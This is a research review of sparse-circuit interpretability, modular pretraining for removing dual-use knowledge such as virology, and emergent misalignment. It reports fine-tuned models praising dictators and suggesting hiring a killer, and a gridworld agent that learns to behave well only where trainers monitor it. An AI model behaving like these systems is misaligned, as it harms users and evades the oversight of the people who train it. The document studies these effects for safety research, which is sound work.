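Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and their circuits had much more trouble passing it. They argue that the weaker test is still acceptable because pushing a model into unfamiliar states should harm performance far more often than help it. But the pruning procedure searches an enormous number of combinations of nodes, so it will find the rare ones that help.

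In February 2026, a researcher outside OpenAI repeated the main experiments with new models trained on simple English stories. The models were tested on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse training does not come only from counting edges.

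The researcher then changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The original task took about 10 nodes, so a circuit for a nonsense rule is harder to find, but 30 nodes is still small for something the model does not do.

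Circuits for the real tasks also misrepresented the model. One circuit included an attention head that, in the complete model, attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It succeeded only because its remaining value nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node was negative on female names after pruning but positive on male names in the complete model. A third contained a node that separated questions from statements only after pruning.

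The most worrying result came from testing the pruned circuits on new inputs. In the sentences with two names, the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. The complete model could not have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, compared with 89 per cent on mixed pairs. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, so anyone who used one to predict the model's answers on those sentences would usually have been wrong.

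Part of the problem comes from the rescaling that also contributes to self-repair, because it amplifies the few contributions that remain after pruning. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

One weakness of the replication is that it set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took around 100 nodes.

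A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that anyone who removes enough nodes from a large network can get almost any result by choosing removals whose effects cancel. The researcher proposed removing the nodes outside the circuit partially, at random or adversarial strengths, as in VPD. The researcher had seen the same problem in parameter decomposition but reported no test on weight-sparse models. The remedy is plausible because this kind of test showed that the six-piece circuit for "her" was incomplete. It might also make the circuits much larger, and someone would have to repeat the comparison with a stricter test to find out whether the sixteenfold advantage survives. The researcher concluded only that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

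### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is not to prune. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from otherwise intact models and recorded where the predictions changed in a large sample of text. They then used a language model to write short Python functions, based on the most affected places, to predict where each weight would matter, for example where the current token is a number.

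To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function said it mattered. Recovery is the share of the damage that this undoes. They then did the reverse and kept the weight only where the function said it did not matter, which gives the inverse recovery. The score is

score = the smaller of (recovery) and (1 − inverse recovery).

If a function recovers 90 per cent of the damage and its opposite recovers 20 per cent, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

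| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent, which matches none of these columns. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

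The gap between sparse and dense models is good evidence for sparse training, because it covers all kinds of text and does not depend on a search for circuits. Part of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, which leaves little to describe. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the functions could use only nearby tokens. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back.

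A function that passes the test shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, so they could not detect weights that compensate for each other.

### Sparse factors for a finished model

The cost of sparse training would matter less if someone could add the sparsity afterwards. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. A connects the inputs to a set of intermediate units, and B connects those units to the outputs. Each unit is a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but it reads from and writes to a limited number of channels. If h is a row of input activations, the method minimises the average of

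‖hW − hAB‖²

with a fixed total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Using real activations puts the accuracy where the model needs it. The method also works from the weights alone, with a larger rise in loss when the factors are very sparse.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factorisations. The combined errors left the model with a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with about as many nonzero weights. The factorisation and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the 2.9 billion used for sparse training.

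On two of four tasks, the two models needed circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit did little or no damage to the sparsely trained model but did damage the factorised GPT-2. The comparison may be unfair to sparse training, because Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues found helpful.

The factorised model may no longer work the way GPT-2 does, because fine-tuning trained it to predict text well, not to match GPT-2's own computation. Yan and colleagues warn that a different sparsity level or sample of text can produce different units. They also found that units feeding into a block's activation function interact widely, so removing one can change the effect of another. They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried.

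### Separable functions or shorter descriptions?

Limiting the number of active neurons, rather than the number of connections, can also make a model's parts readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. Readable neurons can still take part in many tasks, so this result does not show that the model's functions are separate.

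Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit ruins its own task, but they did not compare this with the damage to the other 19 tasks, which a test of functional modularity would require. Zhang came closer by counting the nodes that appeared in at least 90 per cent of a model's class circuits. Deleting 70 per cent of the weights made them more modular, doubling a measure of how clustered they were, but the classes depended on common nodes as much as before. The number of these nodes hardly changed relative to the size of the circuits, and it grew by about 11 per cent when 90 per cent of the weights were deleted.

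Training language models with fewer connections has therefore let researchers write shorter descriptions of how the models work and describe more of their weights. The evidence that functions are separable comes from a few circuits, and the strongest example is the circuit for closing strings. OpenAI has released the sparse models and their circuits, so other researchers could test separability by removing each circuit in turn and measuring how much performance drops on every other task.

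## Keeping dual-use knowledge in removable modules

Researchers had to work out after training what each part of the sparse models did. A developer can instead decide before training which part of a network will learn which subject, and use labels on the training text to send each subject to its part. The main candidates for separate modules are dual-use subjects such as virology, which can help people make vaccines or weapons. If virology had its own module, the developer could leave it on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

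Developers already have two other options. Data filtering removes dangerous text before training. The missing knowledge is hard to add back later, but a developer who wants to offer different subjects to different customers has to train a separate model for each combination. Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress a subject. This takes much less compute, but a little fine-tuning on the subject often restores the knowledge.

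### From masked gradients to reserved neurons

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserved a region of a network for a subject and masked the gradients so that text on the subject mainly changed that region. The model still used the whole network to predict the text.

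The first experiment tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a small language model trained on children's stories. When every story about forests or trees was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

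A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave less clear-cut results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were not specific to virology. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two example documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the method had removed some virology knowledge, though the removal became selective only after the repair.

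Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask acts. The 2024 method blocked gradients as they passed backwards through the activations, which also altered the gradients of earlier weights. Shilov and colleagues computed all the gradients first, then discarded those of all weights outside the reserved part. They also switched the reserved part off for some of the text without biology, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

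Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They then deleted the reserved part and fine-tuned the model on biology to see how fast it would recover. The model needed 350 steps to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50.

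However, the version that removed biology best would be of little use to a vetted laboratory. Even with the reserved part switched on, its loss on biology was no better than that of an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute. Looser masking raised that figure to 70 per cent but left more biology behind after deletion. GRAM is an attempt to combine a capable module with clean removal.

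### Inside a GRAM layer

GRAM adds several small modules beside each block of neurons in a transformer. If h is the input to the layer, its output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h).

E₁ is the large core block, and its switch m₁ is always 1. Each other E is a small module for one specialised subject, and its switch is 0 or 1. The equation resembles the one for a mixture of experts, but GRAM has no router and doesn't have to learn which subject each module handles. The label on the text sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. The attention layers belong to the core, so all subjects share them.

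| Training text | What runs | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The core and, with probability p, one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core with probability q |
| Text without a label | The core and all modules | Everything |

The developer can switch virology off in the finished model by setting that module's switch to 0, so that the module adds nothing to any layer's output. A developer who plans to publish the weights can delete the module. Intermediate settings work too. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised one module's switch from 0 to 1, performance on that module's subject rose steadily and performance on ordinary text stayed level.

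### The compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, so Roland and colleagues converted each loss into an amount of training, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the damage from removing pieces. Roland's team trained an ordinary model on all the text and fitted a curve to its loss over time. The compute ratio is

(training step at which the ordinary model reached this loss) ÷ (its total number of steps).

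Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has the same virology loss that the ordinary model had at step 6,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A model with a lower loss than the finished ordinary model has a ratio above 1.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn from other text. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper will therefore score well above zero, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the virology remains in the model. For the same reason, the realistic target for removal is the score of a filtered model.

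### Aliens and deadlines

The first GRAM experiment trained a model with about 26 million parameters on two million computer-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core. In one of the model's stories, a strange whirring sound wakes a character called Samuel before dawn. With the alien module on, the model had him find a small glowing alien, but with it off, the model had him see tiny robots working in the fields.

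Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several other methods, including low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to a model's weights. For the adapters, they trained a model on the core topics alone, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each of the four special topics. For unlearning, they trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. DEMix, an earlier modular design, gives each subject its own full-size block and has no shared core block. The table gives compute ratios. For its last column, the team fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

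| Method | Core topics | Kept special topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is within 0.02 of filtering in every column, which is less than the uncertainty in most of these figures. Unlearning appears to work reasonably well until fine-tuning restores almost all the removed knowledge. The adapters score lower on removed topics than filtering does, but they also have a weaker core, so part of that difference may be general weakness. DEMix has the same problem to an extreme degree. It does almost as badly on everything else as on the removed topics, because each of its special blocks had to learn ordinary language from a small share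 of the stories.

The two probabilities in the training rules control how strongly the core and the modules depend on each other. When specialised text never updated the core (q = 0), the ratio for removed topics was 0.69, but the core scored only 0.90 and the kept topics 0.88. When it always did (q = 1), the core rose to 0.97 and the kept topics to 1.04, but the removed topics also rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. Letting specialised text update the core helps the model learn but also leaves more of the unwanted topics in the core.

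The other probability, p, protects the core's performance when modules are switched on or off. When no module ever ran on ordinary text during training (p = 0), the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never learned not to interfere on ordinary text. When a module always ran (p = 1), the core came to depend on it and fell to 0.79 without it. Roland and colleagues recommend values between the extremes for both p and q.

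### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens. The core included scientific papers so that a model couldn't improve on virology merely by learning what a paper looks like. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core block.

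GRAM and the adapters both nearly matched data filtering on the core text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects. Unlearning failed again under fine-tuning, this time on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

The methods differ much more in the compute and storage they need than in their scores. The comparison covered five versions of the model, one with the core alone and four with a single special subject added. Filtering needs five complete training runs and leaves the developer with five models to store and serve. Unlearning avoids the extra training runs but still produces a separate model for each version. GRAM and the adapters produce all five versions with the compute of one ordinary run, and the developer serves one model with a few extra parts. The four subjects can also be switched on or off in 16 combinations, which would take 16 training runs with filtering.

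When every label is correct, the frozen model under the adapters has never trained on the special subjects, so removing the adapters leaves a filtered model. The scores don't reflect this advantage over GRAM. In this experiment q was 0.5, so about half of the batches of special text updated the GRAM core, and only tests can establish that little of the dangerous knowledge stayed there.

GRAM did better than low-rank adapters when the team switched on several subjects at once. Its virology score was about the same with the virology module alone as with all four modules, although no more than one module ran at a time in training. With all four adapters on, the model did worse on every subject than with the virology adapter alone. The GRAM modules therefore interact little with one another, at least as measured by prediction loss. Roland and colleagues don't know why the GRAM modules combine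 better. The shape of the modules is probably not the reason, since GRAM gave similar results in a smaller test where its modules were also low-rank adapters.

To match filtering here, the team also had to feed GRAM special text at three or four times that text's share of the data, compared with one or two times for the adapters. They attribute this to the way their program added up gradients from several small batches before each update, which let ordinary text dilute what the modules learned. Correcting the fault in a 200-million-parameter model raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 without the extra special text, and hardly changed the score on removed ones. That check was a single run, but it suggests that the 800-million-parameter results understate what GRAM can retain.

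### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones. At each size, they compared GRAM, adapters and filtering when keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. For all three methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on the core text and virology held up.

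They suggest that small models improve on a specialised subject mostly by learning general language, which the core text also teaches. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement has to come from learning the subject itself. If this is right, removal should become more effective as models grow.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the design of the test accounts for part of that. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That is about 22 per cent of the text the smallest model's module trained on, but 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker who had the same share of the text for every model might do considerably better against the large ones.

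The result for 5 billion parameters also calls for some caution. GRAM's virology score at that size was well above the trend because the team had corrected the gradient fault but kept the extra virology text. The team also trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at the smaller sizes.

### When half the labels are missing

In all these experiments, every document had a correct label. Nobody can label all of a large model's training text correctly, and a filter that misses a virology paper leaves it in. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half of the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text, so the core learned from every special document whose label had been removed. GRAM instead ran and updated all its parts on unlabelled text.

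With all the special subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its core was also slightly weaker, at 0.96 against 0.99, but that loss is too small to explain the gap on the removed subjects.

The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. Suppose the labelled papers have already taught the virology module to predict the technical terms in a sentence about viruses. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is also active and predicts those terms well. Little error remains, so the gradients do little to teach the core the same thing, and the knowledge in the paper collects in the module.

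Some earlier results fit this account. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one channel of a model's residual stream, the words most closely aligned with that channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In their forest experiment, DEMix did badly when labels were missing. DEMix runs only one block per layer at a time, so the block for ordinary stories had to learn about forests by itself. We would expect this result if absorption requires the special part to run on unlabelled text.

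Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, reserving a small part of the model for Spanish. When they fed it Spanish without masking, the gradients relative to the size of the weights were much larger in the reserved part than elsewhere. In a separate run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about one million Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

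Absorption is still a hypothesis. The weights outside the reserved part received gradients of similar size from both languages, and Shilov and colleagues concluded that gradient size can't be the whole explanation. Roland and colleagues also leave the mechanism to future work. Their half-labelled test switched off all four modules together, so it can't show whether unlabelled virology went to the virology module or was spread over all four. For the test to work, they also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative width. This evidence gives a developer with patchy labels good reason to prefer GRAM to filtering, but the developer would need to check that each module can be removed separately.

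### Six million removable sources

A developer may also want to remove something much narrower than a subject, such as one copyrighted book or one person's private information. A separate module for every document would require far too many resources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let documents share a pool of neurons instead. They trained their main model, which has a billion parameters, on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that always run and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 sinks, which run whenever the model trains on that article.

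This method relies on interference between updates rather than limiting what the shared neurons can learn from a document, as GRAM does. Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates tend to overwrite a detail found in only one article. That article's sinks receive fewer conflicting updates, so they fit the detail first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles repeat still build up in the shared neurons.

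To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. They measured the model's knowledge of each fact with a truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. The ratio fell towards zero for most facts found only in the removed article, but hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results were close to those of a model trained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged knowledge of related facts about as fast as knowledge of the target facts.

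They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for the books. With those sinks off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed the effects of a standard unlearning method within ten steps. The separation had little effect on general ability. The new design averaged 56.0 per cent on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size.

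These tests left the sinks' weights in place and only stopped the model from using them. That is enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but anyone with a copy of the weights and the article's title could work out which sinks to turn back on. Ghosal and colleagues mention permanent deletion as an option, but it would have side effects because, with these numbers, each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Deleting the sinks of 80 articles would remove about 63 per cent of the pool.

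The method also suits requests to remove a single article better than requests to remove dangerous knowledge. Someone who asks for one article's removal usually wants the model to keep facts from other sources. But if a dozen papers describe a dangerous technique, removing any one of them would leave the technique in the model. A developer could define all virology papers as a single source, which would make the method much more like GRAM, but would have to do so before training.

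### Knowledge that overlaps

The hardest problem for all these methods is that dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues found almost no separate neurons for academic subjects in ordinary models. GRAM shows that training can create some separation, but it can't make virology independent of the rest of biology. If general biology is enough to work out something dangerous, the core will still contain the knowledge needed to do so.

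When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their Wikipedia model, its loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment rose to that of a model trained with 38 per cent less compute, compared with 5 per cent less on general topics. On the same neighbouring subjects, filtering out only the biology articles was equivalent to training with 7 per cent less compute, and filtering out the neighbouring subjects as well was equivalent to 67 per cent less. Their method removed more biology than either filter, but a medical researcher would notice the weaker performance on medicine.

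Roland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the separation would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training normally updates the whole model on mixed tasks and could teach the core what had been confined to a module. Their largest model is also far smaller than the most capable current systems, and they warn that building GRAM into a real training program would take considerable work.

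Most of the evidence also concerns how well the models predict text. A higher loss on virology papers probably means less ability to help with virology, but Roland and colleagues didn't ask their models to plan an experiment or find a fault in a protocol. Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous capabilities. An inspector would want tests of those capabilities before relying on a switch.

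### Removing knowledge and changing conduct

Even perfect removal would only limit what a model knows. It wouldn't make the model more honest or more willing to accept correction, and it wouldn't stop the model from misusing the knowledge it still had. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to this. They present the method as one layer of protection among several.

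Cloud and colleagues tried to route behavior in a very simple setting. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one of which held a diamond and another a ghost. The trainers wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could see which of the two it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell which squares they were monitoring. Ordinary training rewarded it for reaching either the diamond or the ghost when the trainers couldn't check, and it learned to avoid monitored ghosts but go to unmonitored ones when they were close.

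The gradient-routed agent had one module for each destination. When the trainers could see which destination it had reached, they updated only that destination's module. After training, they ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of squares monitored, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30 per cent. It also went to the diamond when nobody was monitoring, which ordinary training had failed to make it do.

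This result is promising for oversight, but the task had two goals that were easy to tell apart, and each module could control the agent by itself. A language model's honesty or obedience may not be separable from its other behaviour in this way, because training that changes one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated.

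## How training one behaviour changes others

A language model's behaviours are not always separable. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned only to write insecure code also praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a more surprising case of entanglement than the neurons shared by code and mathematics, because writing insecure code and praising dictators don't obviously require the same skill.

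### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* (2026). The researchers then asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When a user complained about her husband, for example, the model suggested hiring a killer.

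The 20 per cent figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Another language model scored each answer in both sets from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the rate reached 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* (2026).

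Two controls helped to identify the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained on the insecure answers also showed none when the training requests asked for insecure code for teaching. The insecure code was the same, so it can't explain the effect alone. The difference seems to be what the answers imply about whoever gives them, since a teacher may have good reasons to show a flaw, but someone who hides one from a user probably doesn't.

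### A shared representation of character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They also produced it by training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, also produced it in a reasoning model. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

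They searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then tested these features by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations h:

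h_new = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The team selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly while keeping incoherent answers to no more than 10 per cent. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

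One proposed explanation is that, in the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, including villains. When the model is later fine-tuned on insecure code, strengthening a feature for a malicious character makes that code more likely and so lowers the loss. The same feature also influences the model's answers about marriage and politics. On this account, these behaviours are already coupled before fine-tuning.

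The toxic persona feature affects only some kinds of bad behaviour. Strengthening it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also led to different mixtures of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. It also warns that anyone relying on a single rate can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment.

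The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment, because its activity rose when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data.

Researchers at Anthropic approached the problem from the other end. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) began with a description of a trait, such as evil, and looked for a matching direction, which they called a persona vector. They had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite, then subtracted the average activations:

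persona vector = average with the trait − average with its opposite.

Developers can suppress a trait by subtracting the vector that represents it from the model's activations as the model writes, or monitor the trait by tracking activity along that vector, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors and argued that these shifts could explain emergent misalignment.

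### Tests in other models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports OpenAI's account of where the features come from.

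Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted four directions from each of four subjects. Directions from different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions would give less than 0.001.

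Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so a developer could not use this method to get the narrow change without the broad one. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the misalignment.

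One result conflicts with the original study. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the version for teaching. These rates are low and come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, so they don't overturn the original teaching control, but that control is important evidence that implied intent matters.

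Another experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, supports the idea that it matters who the speaker is. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight harmful examples in a model's prompt. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32 to 34 per cent of its new answers were misaligned, compared with about 1 per cent when the same text appeared as documents.

### Similarity to the training data

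The main rival explanation is that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the average training example in the original model's activations. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training set. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer's result. Still, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

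The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Format should matter much less if fine-tuning simply switched on a general evil character.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether different models share one direction for misalignment. Earlier researchers had found very similar directions in models trained on different sets of bad advice. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice. But the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's direction from that model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code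 model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. A developer who found a misalignment direction in one model and removed it from another could make the second model more misaligned.

Their final argument is weaker. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data. The average correlation across four models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. They concluded that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But in Olmo the instruction gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning. Questions that resemble the training data might also evoke a learned character more strongly. The evidence counts against a single character that controls the model's answers in every context, but the model could still have features for character that matter more in some contexts than in others.

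*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning breaks the restraints developers add after the first stage of training. A simple version of this idea doesn't fit OpenAI's results, since GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that the model loses some of its ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes testing this by preserving that ability during harmful fine-tuning and checking whether the assistant still becomes malicious.

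### Safety features and language

Safety behaviour can also be coupled to the language of a conversation. Models that refuse harmful requests in English comply more often in other languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages to find out why. The experiments on specialised language neurons described earlier didn't test refusal, so they don't show whether language is easy to separate from it.

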